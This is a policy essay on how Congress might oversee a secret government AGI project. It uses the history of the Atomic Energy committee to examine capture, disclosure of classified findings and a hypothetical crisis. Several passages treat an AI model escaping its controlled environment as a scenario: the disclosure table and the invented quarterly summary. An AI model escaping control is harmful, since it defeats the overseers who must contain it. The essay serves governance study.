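Some members seek a seat on the oversight committee because the program spends money in their state or district. Senators on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy included Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, home of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory; Henry Jackson of Washington, home of the Hanford plutonium plant; and Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee, home of Oak Ridge. According to *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a trade journalist's hostile history in Power Magazine, the committee took great care to steer nuclear spending to its members' states and districts.

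Members can also come to depend on the program for information. The JCAE was allowed to borrow the staff and facilities of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and the Congressional Research Service notes that observers thought this blurred the line between the two. Representative Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to which body.

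Committee members are flattered when officials share secrets with them, and officials can stop sharing. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy guarded its privileged access, and in 1956 it was annoyed that an Atomic Energy Commissioner had disclosed a safety report to a House subcommittee rather than to the committee.

Industry can offer members campaign money while they serve and jobs afterward. Representative Chet Holifield, who chaired the JCAE more than once, lobbied for General Electric after leaving Congress.

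Staff can also move back and forth between the committee and the agency it oversees. James Ramey, an AEC lawyer, became the JCAE's staff director in 1956. President Kennedy nominated him to the AEC in 1962, and he stayed there until 1973. Staff can also be won over without changing jobs. When Senator Stuart Symington joined the committee in 1971, he was disturbed by the "most unbelievable influence" that Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear submarine program, had inside it.

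### What the nuclear committee pushed for

Admirers credited the JCAE with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers opposed a crash program. The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, lobbied President Truman for one, and Truman approved it in January 1950.

In 1956 the committee's Democrats wanted the government to build several kinds of power reactor because they thought private utilities were too slow. Gore called it "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat." According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, their bill passed the Senate by 49 to 40, but the House sent it back to committee by 203 to 191. The parties disagreed about who should build reactors, but hardly anyone proposed building fewer.

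The committee then turned to insurance. Private insurers would cover only about $60 million per accident, so the Price-Anderson bill provided up to $500 million more from the government and capped the industry's liability. In March 1957 the AEC released a study of a very unlikely worst case, in which half of a reactor's radioactive material escaped. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and about $7 billion in property damage, more than 12 times the combined private and government coverage.

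A General Electric official told the committee that the company would stop work on a reactor near Chicago if the bill failed. One member concluded that "this committee has the ball and we have to carry it," and the others agreed. Holifield, citing the study, cast the only committee vote against the bill. Because support was so broad, a later job with General Electric doesn't prove an earlier bargain.

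The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was much less energetic about uranium miners. Many were dying of lung cancer from radioactive gas, and several federal agencies had failed for decades to deal with the well-documented danger, according to the Department of Labor's *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines*. The committee wasn't the only one to blame, but it had a legal right to any agency's atomic information. It began the 11 days of hearings recorded in its *Radiation Exposure of Uranium Miners* (1967) only after a Washington Post article drew attention to the deaths.

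### What it forced into the open

The best argument in the committee's favor is its fight over the Fermi reactor. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. In June the AEC's outside safety experts wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to assure the public's safety. The AEC withheld the letter. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House Appropriations subcommittee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the commissioners hadn't yet voted on the permit.

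The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the experts' conclusions to the same subcommittee and then told Anderson, who by then chaired the JCAE. Anderson demanded the letter. The AEC sent it but asked the committee to keep it confidential, so the committee sent it back. Anderson told Michigan's governor what it contained.

The AEC issued the permit in August over Murray's opposition, but it released the letter in October and later gave the committee other safety reports. The company built the reactor, and part of its fuel melted in 1966 without a dangerous release of radiation.

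The committee's motives were mixed. Anderson and Strauss disliked each other, an election was coming, and the Democrats had just lost the reactor vote. The committee also learned of the warning by luck, after a dissenting commissioner revealed it to a rival committee while asking for more research money.

Senator Anderson attached three rules to the reactor insurance bill. They gave the safety experts a permanent place in law, made their reports public, and required a public hearing on every power reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) objected, but it accepted the rules because it badly wanted the insurance. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) also held open hearings on radioactive fallout in the spring of 1957, recorded in *The Nature of Radioactive Fallout and Its Effects on Man* (1957). Members who believe in a program can still challenge it, but most of the JCAE's anger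 at the AEC was about how slowly it moved.

### How critics ended the monopoly

By the early 1970s people living near new power plants were asking about accidents and waste, and some JCAE members were having doubts. The committee had nearly always won its disputes with the AEC when it was united. In 1973, with the committee divided, the AEC's new head, Dixie Lee Ray, was able to reorganize the agency's staff without its approval.

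In 1974 the House gave its Interior Committee a share of the oversight of civilian nuclear power. Symington sponsored a bill, described in the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 3802* (1974), that required members of the 28-year-old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) to report every year to both chambers, as openly as possible. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the JCAE a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" and argued for abolishing it, according to *Industry wins nuclear battles, but war goes on*. House Democrats took away the JCAE's legislative power in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August.

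Many of those Democrats wanted to slow nuclear power down, so this was partly a change of policy. It also depended on reactors that the public could see. Critics of a secret AGI project would have nothing similar to organize around, so its committee could stay captured much longer.

### Why members gain little from looking hard

McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators sensibly wait for complaints ("fire alarms") instead of searching for problems themselves ("police patrols"). Waiting also wins votes, because a member who answers a complaint helps someone who will remember it at the next election, whereas a search may find nothing.

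The few people who can raise an alarm about a secret program mostly benefit from it. Contractors, laboratory directors and generals have clearances, but they tend to complain about delays and small budgets, so a committee that waited for complaints would mainly hear that the project should go faster.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that members of Congress neglect intelligence oversight for electoral reasons, since few voters care about it and interest groups are weak. She added that Congress had made this worse by limiting terms on the intelligence committees and leaving other committees in control of the money.

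A committee overseeing an AGI project would probably face both neglect and capture. Satellites and spies bring modest benefits to most districts, but huge data centers and power plants would bring billions of dollars to a few. Members from those districts would compete for seats on the committee, while their colleagues would have no reason to want them.

### Term limits

Holifield and Melvin Price joined the JCAE when it began in 1946, and both were still there in the 1970s. The intelligence committees were designed to prevent such long service. The House has generally allowed members to serve on its committee for only four of any six consecutive Congresses, or eight years out of 12, with exceptions for its leaders. The Senate also had an eight-year limit but dropped it in 2004, shortly after the 9/11 Commission recommended that members serve without set terms so that they could build expertise.

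Term limits would leave the committee with less experienced members. With an eight-year limit and a quarter of the seats changing every two years, members would have served an average of three years on the first day of a new Congress. With a 12-year limit and a sixth of the seats changing every two years, the average would be five. Election defeats and retirements would lower both averages.

Eight years seems the better limit for an AGI committee. Technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, and permanent staff can make up for two lost years of members' experience more easily than for members' lost independence. But the limits must be staggered, or every founding member would leave at once. The first members could draw lots for terms of two, four, six or eight years, much as the first senators drew lots to stagger their terms in 1789.

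### AI companies' money in the 2026 elections

AI investors and executives prepared early for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. The first candidate the group said it would oppose was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

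A super PAC can influence committee members without giving them money, because it buys its own advertising. A member who has watched a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile ads may avoid the subject. Federal contractors may not contribute to candidates or super PACs, but their executives and investors may contribute their own money. Hiring the leading AI companies for the project would therefore stop only part of this spending.

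Party leaders will fill the new Congress's committee seats in January 2027. Before appointing anyone to oversee AGI, they should check the Federal Election Commission's records and publish what AI companies, executives and investors spent to help or defeat that person. This would cost almost nothing. Spending that helped a member wouldn't prove capture, but voters and colleagues would know about it.

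### Testing the remedies

The most obvious remedy is to change how Congress fills the seats. Both intelligence committees already reserve seats for members of related committees. According to Kaiser, the Senate takes one member of each party from each of those committees, while the House takes only one member from each. An AGI committee could copy the Senate's rule and allow no more than a third of its members to come from states with large project sites. These rules would exclude some of the keenest members and might leave seats empty. Geographic balance alone may not be enough, since the JCAE by custom had members from every region, and this mostly reduced arguments over who got the contracts.

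Giving the minority party power to call witnesses and demand documents would help when the parties disagree. German law lets a quarter of an inquiry committee's members insist on hearing evidence. A weaker US law from 1928 lets seven members of the House's main oversight committee request information from agencies, but it has led to years of litigation over whether courts can enforce it. The minority could also use the power for partisan harassment. The larger problem is that capture often includes both parties. Holifield was in the majority party when he cast the lone vote against the insurance bill, so a minority-party right would not have helped him. Any three members, regardless of party, should be able to call a witness, and any one member should be able to demand a specific test report.

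The Fermi case is the best evidence for giving a second committee access, since the safety warning came out at a rival committee's hearing. But a second committee would take up more of officials' time, and it may have the same bias as the first. In the Fermi case, the subcommittee's 1956 hearings were mostly about why the AEC was building reactors so slowly.

Congress should also separate the money for building AI from the money for checking it. Anderson proposed splitting the AEC into promotional and regulatory agencies in 1956, and Congress did so in 1974. An early law review article, *The Energy Reorganization Act Of 1974*, asked whether the new regulator would guard the public interest. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the new agency. For the AGI project, the lead committee could write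 the development budget while the second committee set the budgets of the safety board and the inspector general. The lead committee would lose some bargaining power, and the safety budget would need a guaranteed minimum in case the second committee neglected it.

A paid critic on the committee's staff would write the case against each major approval and send it to every member. Staffing the critic's office with one AI specialist and one lawyer would cost about $630,000 a year at the salaries assumed for the technical unit. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues suggest that people assigned to play devil's advocate stimulate less fresh thinking than people who really disagree. The committee should therefore hire someone with a record of skepticism, give that person a fixed six-year term, and stop the chair from cutting the office's budget.

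Recusal rules can limit financial conflicts of interest, but they do little about members' enthusiasm for the project. Members of the committee should own no shares in individual AI or chip companies, though broad index funds would be fine. A member whose district has a project site could question officials about it but shouldn't vote on its funding. Former House members must already wait one year before lobbying Congress, and former senators must wait two. For work on behalf of the project's contractors, a five-year wait would be better, and it should also apply to senior staff. Longer bans would make it harder to recruit AI experts, so Congress might have to pay them during part of the wait.

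An outside panel of former judges, inspectors general and retired members, all with clearances, would review the committee every four years. It could read the committee's files and report to the leaders of both chambers. Common Cause's report on the JCAE appeared less than a year before Congress abolished that committee, though it was already losing power. Leaders can also ignore a review, as they largely did with the 9/11 Commission's review of congressional oversight. To make that harder, the committee's charter should expire after eight years unless both chambers vote to renew it.

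If Congress could adopt only some of these measures, it should start with the second committee and the rights for individual members, because both would still work if most of the lead committee had been captured. The recusal rules and the critic depend more on the lead committee's good faith.

### Signs that a committee has been captured

Congress can look for capture before a scandal reveals it. Each of these signs also has an innocent explanation, which reviewers should check first.

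| Sign | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Members complain almost entirely about delays | Hearing transcripts | The project may really be behind |
| No witness from outside the project in six months | Witness lists | Few outsiders have clearances |
| No recorded dissent in a year | Votes and committee reports | Members settled their differences in private |
| The committee repeatedly adds money for larger models but not for testing | Budget tables | The president's testing budget was already generous |
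| Senior staff regularly leave for contractors | Employment records | Few employers need AI experts with clearances |
| The committee opposes access for other committees | Letters between chairs | A recent leak |
| Members learn of serious problems from reporters or another committee | Dates in the notice log | The project hid the problem from everyone |
| Requests for documents go unanswered and nobody follows up | The staff's request log | Staff found the answer another way |

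The second committee's staff should compile this table every year, because the lead committee would be judging itself if it did so. If three or more signs appear without a convincing explanation, the outside review should begin at once.

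## Making classified findings public

If an outside panel concluded that the oversight committee had stopped doing its job, voters might never hear about it because the evidence was classified. A committee that does its job well has the same problem. If its members learned that agencies were using the project's AI to search Americans' messages without warrants, the president could refuse to declassify that fact. The committee could then vote to publish it under its chamber's rules or bargain with the executive branch over what to release. One member could also reveal it in Congress, where the Constitution protects what members say.

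### Publishing by vote

Both intelligence committees have rules for publishing classified information against the executive branch's wishes. The Senate's is section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, which created its committee in 1976, and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Procedure for the 117th Congress* gives the full text:

1. Any committee member may ask for a vote on publishing, and the committee must hold it within five days.
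2. If the committee votes to publish something that the executive branch supplied and wants kept secret, it consults the Senate's two party leaders and then notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object, personally and in writing, and must certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. Without an objection, the committee may publish.
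4. If the president objects, a majority of the committee or the two leaders together may refer the question to the full Senate.
5. The Senate discusses it in closed session, starting on the fourth day it meets after the referral and ending by the ninth. It then votes in public without revealing the information. It can release all or part of the material, refuse, or leave the decision to the committee.

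Clause 11(g) of House Rule X is similar but doesn't require the committee to consult the party leaders. Kaiser points out that after an objection, only the full House can approve a release, while the Senate can let its committee decide.

If nobody delayed, the Senate's process would take about four weeks. But the talks with party leaders have no deadline, and nobody has to refer a president's objection to the full Senate, as the legal blog Point of Order (2014) explains. The Senate has apparently never voted under section 8. The resolution's drafters expected such votes to be rare, though Senator Frank Church thought important disputes over secrecy should go to the full Senate.

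Congress was bolder just before it wrote these rules. In November 1975 Church's committee published its report on CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, although President Ford had asked it not to. The Senate discussed the report in closed session but did not vote on it. A House committee investigating the same agencies had less success. In September 1975 it published a passage about the 1973 Middle East war, and officials complained that four words in it revealed American eavesdropping on Egypt. Ford stopped sending the committee classified documents until it agreed to let him make the final decision on releases. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the committee's final report unless Ford approved it. A newspaper published a leaked copy within weeks.

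### The memo of 2018

The House intelligence committee first used clause 11(g) on January 29, 2018, to publish a four-page memo by its Republican staff. The memo alleged that the FBI and the Justice Department had misled a secret court to get permission to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. According to the memo, they hadn't told the court that Trump's opponents had paid for some of the evidence. The committee's Republican majority also voted against publishing the Democrats' reply, as the Federation of American Scientists reported.

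Trump declassified the memo four days later, over the Justice Department's objections, according to The Press Democrat's *Text of declassified GOP memo targeting FBI's Russia probe* (2018). White House counsel Donald McGahn wrote in the letter announcing the decision that the administration was treating the committee's vote as a request for declassification (White House, 2018). Because the president agreed to the release, it did not test whether the committee could have published the memo without his consent.

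The committee voted to publish the Democrats' ten-page reply on February 5. In a second letter (White House, 2018), dated February 9, McGahn wrote that Trump was "inclined to declassify" it but couldn't yet because of sensitive passages, and offered the Justice Department's help with revisions. The committee could arguably have published the reply anyway, because the rule requires the president to object personally and certify the harm, but McGahn had signed the letter and it contained no certification. The committee accepted the help, and on February 24 Boyd (2018), for the Justice Department, cleared a redacted version. The reply was released 19 days after the committee's vote, compared with four days for the majority's memo.

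The majority's complaint had some substance. In December 2019 the department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the wiretap applications. But for three weeks voters had been able to read only one side's account of the secret evidence. A committee that favored the AGI project could likewise publish a reassuring account of a safety test and vote against releasing the dissent. Any release about the project should therefore include the minority's statement, and both sides' statements should be reviewed on the same schedule.

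### What one member can do alone

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause provides that members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017) explains that the clause exists mainly to protect the legislature from the executive branch and the courts.

The best-known case was on the night of June 29, 1971, when Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska called a meeting of the subcommittee on public buildings, which he chaired. He read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, and put all 47 volumes into the record. Gravel explained that the war had used up money for public buildings. The trial court declined to examine this explanation because judges rarely question legislators' purposes. Newspapers had been publishing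 extracts for two weeks, so he revealed less than he would have if the whole study had still been secret.

A grand jury then subpoenaed Leonard Rodberg, an aide who had joined Gravel's staff that same day. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that nobody could prosecute or question the senator about the hearing, and that aides have the same protection for work that would be protected if the member did it. But Gravel had also allegedly arranged for Beacon Press to publish the papers, and the Court held that this wasn't part of legislating, so the grand jury could ask Rodberg about it. The grand jury could also ask where the documents had come from, provided the questions didn't touch on legislative acts.

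Under the Speech or Debate Clause, a member of Congress could read a finding about the project aloud at a hearing or on the floor without fear of prosecution. The clause would not protect a member who handed the finding to a reporter, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that it doesn't cover press releases or newsletters either. It would also not protect the engineer who supplied the document, which is one reason to send sources through the inspector general.

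A member's own chamber can still punish them. Under section 8, the Senate's ethics committee must investigate leaks of the intelligence committee's secrets and can recommend censure, removal from a committee or expulsion, which takes a two-thirds vote. The Senate censured Timothy Pickering in 1811 for reading confidential papers in open session, which is close to what Gravel did. The House's ethics committee can also investigate such leaks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). Modern punishments are rare, and in 1995 the House did not punish Robert Torricelli, partly because its rules had been unclear.

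Members who know important secrets seldom risk disclosing them. By 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall knew that the NSA was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. They warned publicly that Americans would be angry to learn how the government was interpreting the law, but they didn't reveal the program. The public learned about it in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a contractor who also leaked a huge number of other secrets. In its commentary *Disclosure of FISA Court Opinions*, the Federation of American Scientists argued that Congress could have avoided much of the turmoil by pressing earlier for disclosure of the program's outline and the FISA court's legal rulings.

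Some reluctance by members to disclose findings on their own is sensible, because one member can't easily judge what a disclosure would reveal, and the chamber may have rejected the release for good reasons. Individual disclosure should remain as a last resort for when a committee has been captured or intimidated.

### The Senate's interrogation report

Most classified findings reach the public through negotiation. The Senate intelligence committee began its study of the CIA's interrogation program in March 2009 and approved a report of more than 6,700 pages in December 2012. On April 3, 2014, it voted to send its findings and a summary of about 500 pages to President Obama for declassification. The CIA helped decide what to black out in a report about its own conduct. In August the committee rejected the first redacted version, and the two sides argued for months over details such as whether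 the report could use false names for CIA officers. The committee published the summary on December 9, together with a rebuttal by its Republican members.

The review alone took 250 days, and more than nine-tenths of the report is still classified.

Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, said the CIA also searched computers the committee was using for the study. The Federation of American Scientists' *Did CIA Violate the Constitution’s Speech or Debate Clause?* describes the view of Congressional Research Service analysts that this might have violated the clause. A committee that worked on the AGI project's computers would risk the same kind of search, so it should write its reports on its own computers.

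The committee never invoked section 8, but it had some leverage by the end of 2014. Udall had just lost his seat and said he might read the report into the record if negotiations failed. The committee's Democrats also had a strong reason to settle, because Republicans were about to take control of the Senate. The White House wanted a summary published too, so it is hard to know how much Udall's threat mattered.

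Without that kind of pressure, negotiation can last much longer. The executive branch withheld 28 pages of the report from Congress's 2002 inquiry into the September 11 attacks until July 2016. Congress can order declassification by law, as it did for other September 11 records in 2022. But that law required the director of national intelligence to declassify them "appropriately", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025), which left officials plenty of discretion.

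Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can publish its findings only after the prime minister reviews them, as Malik and colleagues note, and the prime minister can remove anything that would harm the agencies' work. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but it was not published until July 2020, after a general election. The committee's practice of marking each gap with asterisks is worth copying, because it lets readers see where text was removed.

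### Which facts to publish

In June 1943 Representative Andrew May, chairman of the House Military Affairs Committee, told reporters that American submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges to explode too shallow. The admiral in charge of the Pacific submarines later blamed May for the loss of ten submarines and 800 men. His estimate is doubtful, but the remark was dangerous because it revealed how Japan could make its depth charges more effective, and voters didn't need that information.

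The AGI project would have secrets of this kind. It would also have secrets that mostly concern whether officials are obeying the law.

| Fact | Value to a rival | Value to voters | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training methods | Very high | Almost none | Secret |
| Security flaws the AI has found | High until someone fixes them | Some | Secret until fixed |
| How a model escaped control | High | Some | Secret |
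| That a model escaped control | Fairly low | Very high | Public |
| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Moderate | High | Public as below, near or above the limit |
| Whom the model must obey | Low | Very high | Public in full |
| Legal opinions the project relies on | Low without names and targets | Very high | Public with those removed |
| Use inside the United States | Low | Very high | Public, with the legal authority and number of people affected |
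| Total spending | Low | High | Public |

Officials may object to nearly every "public" in the last column, as they did to publishing the intelligence budget. The Senate's 1976 resolution required the committee to study whether to disclose that budget, and since 2007 the government has published the national total every year without any obvious damage. Officials also tend to classify too much. Elizabeth Goitein, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, testified to senators that this was the main cause of excessive secrecy (Goitein, 2023).

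News that a model had escaped control might encourage a rival to attack while the project's staff were busy responding, so the committees could delay the news until the staff had regained control, but for no more than 90 days. A rival could also combine facts that are harmless separately. For example, it could estimate the size of each training run from total spending and the number of runs. The committees' technical staff should therefore check each release against everything already published.

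### A summary every three months

Committees shouldn't have to start a fight every time they want to tell voters something. Each quarter the two oversight committees should publish a short unclassified summary whose headings never change, so that a missing answer stands out. Malik and colleagues propose something similar for autonomous cyber weapons, a redacted public finding based on a committee's review of the classified evidence. An invented example for the project might read:

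> From April to June the project trained two models, both below the legal ceiling. It missed one required test and reported the model as having the ability the test measures. The safety board approved three requests and refused one. A model left its controlled environment once, and the staff regained control the same day. Nobody changed whom the models must obey. No agency used the models inside the United States. The president issued no emergency orders. The inspector general had full access. The committees withheld one passage after an objection. Two members disagree with this summary, and their statement follows.

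Most of this would come from notices, board votes and certificates that the committees already receive. Committee staff could finish a draft within 15 days of the end of the quarter and send it to the president, who would have 10 days to object. Ten days is twice what the current rules allow, and in 2018 officials needed only four days to mark the sensitive parts of a ten-page memo.

The president would have to make any objection personally, identifying particular passages, explaining the harm and suggesting other wording. Everything else would be published on day 30, with each omission marked. Either committee could then send a disputed passage to its full chamber, which would have to vote within 10 session days. If the president didn't reply in time, the whole summary would be published.

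Each chamber can adopt the deadline and the forced vote through its own rules, without the president's signature. But section 8 and clause 11(g) cover only the intelligence committees, so the armed services committees or a new joint committee would need to be given the same power. In 2016 a coalition of 33 organizations recommended extending it to other committees and to the minority, according to Just Security's *The White House Latest Move to Undermine Congressional Authority*. A House member may also be able to bypass a reluctant committee. According to a note in the *Rules of the House of Representatives* (2019), clause 11(g) restricts only the committee, so the House itself can release anything properly presented to it in secret session.

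Publishing a fact this way doesn't declassify it, so the project's engineers could still be punished for confirming it. The law that sets up the project should let employees discuss anything in a published summary.

### Who has the last word

McGahn's letters relied on the claim that the Constitution gives the president control over national security secrets. He cited *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court decided that an appeals board couldn't second-guess the Navy's refusal to give a laborer at a submarine base a security clearance. The case did not concern whether Congress can publish secrets, and the Court wrote that judges avoid such questions "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise."

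Congress has legislated on secrecy before, most obviously for nuclear weapons. The Constitution also requires each chamber to publish a journal of its proceedings, except for the parts that "in their Judgment" require secrecy, so Congress has authority over some of these decisions. In *Gravel*, the Court left open what would happen if a whole chamber ordered a publication. Congress has the better argument that it can release findings over a president's objection, though no court has ruled on such a release.

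A president who lost such a dispute could still send Congress less information, as Ford did in 1975. Doing so would have worse consequences for the president under this design, because the project couldn't spend money on new training without its monthly statement to the committees. But no rule can prevent officials from meeting the formal requirements while becoming much less candid in meetings.

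If the committees wrongly withhold a finding, they can reconsider three months later, but they can't undo publication. That is reason enough to accept almost any objection to publishing weights, methods and unfixed flaws. It is a much weaker reason to withhold facts about legality and control. Secrecy kept courts and voters from challenging the phone records program for years, and the disclosure that ended the secrecy was far less careful than a committee's would have been.

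Supporters of strong disclosure powers argue that Congress would rarely need to use them, because officials who expect a vote will settle in private. Point of Order identifies three stages at which they could settle: when the Senate's leaders step in, when the president decides what to object to, and when the committee decides whether to refer the objection. The Democrats' memo fits this argument fairly well, since a committee vote got most of it released in under three weeks. But Congress has never carried out the threat of disclosure under these rules, so officials may doubt that it will. The committees could make the threat more believable by sending one small, low-risk dispute to a full vote in the project's first year. Whatever the result, members would learn how the procedure worked before they needed it for something serious.

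## Testing the design on a fast-moving crisis

Members could test the rest of the design in the same way, on an invented crisis. In this one, it is Saturday, August 14, 2027, and Congress is away until September 7. At 9 a.m. the project's testers find that a new model succeeds half the time on AI research tasks that would take a skilled person 140 hours. The law requires a report once that figure reaches 100 hours, and the safety board would stop work at 200.

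The project's leaders expect the model to make their research five times as fast. They have intelligence that a rival state is about to start using a similar model, and they want theirs in use by 9 a.m. on Monday. On Sunday evening the safety board agrees by four votes to one, which leaves Congress as the only outside check. The dissenter objects that the staff could check only a fifth of what the model would produce.

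### How fast Congress and the president have moved

Congress can pass a law in a weekend. In March 2005, after most members had gone home for Easter, it let the parents of Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged Florida woman, ask a federal judge to have her feeding tube reconnected. Harry Reid, the Senate's Democratic leader, agreed to the plan by phone from the Middle East, according to the Sun Journal. The Senate passed the bill on Sunday afternoon with three senators present, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Approves Schiavo Review in U.S. Court* reported. The House passed it 203 to 58 at 12:45 a.m., and President Bush signed it within the hour. But the law concerned one family and needed no secret briefings, and the Senate's leaders had agreed on it beforehand.

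Larger laws have taken one or two weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007) covers the 2001 force authorization day by day. The White House sent a draft on September 12, both chambers passed a revised text on September 14, and Bush signed it on September 18. Party leaders negotiated the text without a committee report, but they did remove a phrase that would have let the president use force against any future terrorism or aggression. Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, later wrote that minutes before the vote the White House also asked for authority to use force inside the United States, and that he refused. The request does not appear in the official record of the debate.

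The House rejected a motion that would have made the president report every 60 days. The Senate had already agreed to hold no more votes until the following Wednesday, so any change by the House would have delayed the law for days.

The 2008 bank rescue became law 14 days after the Treasury proposed it. *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil* (Webel and Murphy, 2009) recounts that the Treasury released a three-page plan on September 19. The House rejected a longer version by 228 to 205 on September 29. The Senate passed another version on October 1, and on October 3 the House accepted it by 263 to 171 and Bush signed it.

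The executive branch can move much faster when it doesn't need a vote. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the US government sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Since the company couldn't check users' nationality, it turned off both models for everyone.

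A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used its existing power over exports, so Congress did not have to vote. The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable to the public on July 1.

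### Leaders-only briefings

Suppose first that the existing committees oversee the project and officials tell only the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. On Sunday at 4 p.m., officials reach three of the four on secure phones. The fourth is traveling abroad. They describe the test result and the rival's progress, and say the model will start work in the morning. One member asks to send an aide who understands AI, and the officials refuse. The safety board hasn't voted yet, so nobody on the call hears about the dissent.

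The project puts the model to work on Monday. When Congress returns on day 24, the other committee members still don't know. On day 40 the project starts training a successor, using methods the model devised. By day 90, November 12, the project has done research that would have taken more than 14 months at the old pace. The worried member has complained to the White House twice but can't tell colleagues what to vote against.

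### Notice without a vote

Now suppose a joint committee oversees the project and the intelligence committees receive the same material. The law requires notice within 72 hours of the test result, but no waiting period or vote. The deadline is Tuesday at 9 a.m., a day after the model starts work, so a director could obey the law and still tell Congress too late. The shorter 24-hour deadline wouldn't help, because it applies only once AI has tripled the speed of research.

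From Tuesday the committees do much better than the four leaders did. They have the scores and the dissent, and by day 10 their staff have questioned the testers and confirmed that the project has too few reviewers. On day 38 both chambers pass a bill that limits the model's use until the project has enough reviewers. The president vetoes it on day 49. The project moves 200 engineers into reviewing, partly to win over members before the override vote, which fails. But it had already started training the successor on day 40, as it did under leaders-only briefings.

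### Notice, approval and an emergency clause

In the full design, the director must notify the same committees seven days before anyone first uses a new model, Congress must approve any training above the legal ceiling, and emergency powers expire after 10 days. The director sends the notice on Saturday at noon, so the model can be used from the following Saturday at noon.

The emergency clause wouldn't shorten the wait, because a rival's progress is neither an armed attack nor a cyberattack that threatens lives. Even a president who stretched the definition would gain only about five days, and would have to call Congress back on the first day and face a vote in each chamber by the eighth. Recalls have precedent, since presidents have called special sessions 45 times, according to Fox News. The president could also ask Congress to pass a law waiving the wait, which it could do overnight if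 its leaders agreed, as it did in 2005.

Suppose nobody passes a waiver. Cleared staff rerun the tests during the week and read the dissent. The project's leaders know they will soon need votes for the successor, so they find more reviewers. The model starts work on day 7. On day 30 the director requests approval for the successor, which would exceed the ceiling. The law guarantees a vote by day 45, and both chambers approve the run by then, on condition that people review all the code that goes into it. The project has been preparing data and computers in the meantime, and it starts training on day 47, a week later than in the other two versions.

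This run-through also shows a gap in the seven-day wait. The wait covers only a model's first use, so it wouldn't apply if engineers had been using the model for routine coding since July. The law should start a new wait whenever a model first passes the reporting level for automated research, even if staff already use it for other work.

| | Leaders-only briefings | Notice without a vote | Notice, approval and emergency clause |
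|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows when the model starts work | Three members, without staff | Nobody in Congress until the next day | All members of the joint and intelligence committees, and their cleared staff |
| Who can object | Those members, privately | Both sets of committees, but stopping the project takes two-thirds of each chamber | The committees for a week before use, then a majority of either chamber on the successor |
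| What stops by default | Nothing | Nothing | First use for seven days, the successor until Congress approves it, and emergency use after 10 days |
| What is irreversible when Congress acts | After day 90: a successor that the project depends on, and research nobody outside has checked | Day 49: seven weeks of research with the model, some of it already in the successor | Day 45: about five weeks of research with the model, but no successor |

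### Whether oversight would lose the race

The project's leaders would object that a week is too much to give up. At five times the normal speed, seven days amount to five weeks of research. If the rival uses that time, its lead could keep growing. Americans can vote out a president who abuses AI, but they might never recover from losing to a hostile state with much better weapons. So even a small chance of losing could outweigh a larger chance of abuse.

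Whether a week's wait is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the chance of an abuse of power and how bad losing the race would be by comparison. To estimate this roughly, suppose the project could finish anywhere from a year behind its rival to a year ahead, with every gap equally likely. A week's delay would then change the winner about 1% of the time (7 days out of 730). If losing were ten times as bad as an abuse of power, the wait would have to cut the chance of abuse by 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. If they were equally bad, one point would be enough. A project that introduced six new models a year, with a week's wait for each, would lose six weeks, and the chance that the delays changed the winner would be nearly 6%.

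Those numbers are a fair argument against waiting at every step, but a weak one against notifying the committees. The testers have already written up their results, and sending them to the committees takes hours at most. Work can continue in the meantime, and a few dozen extra readers would add little to the risk of a leak.

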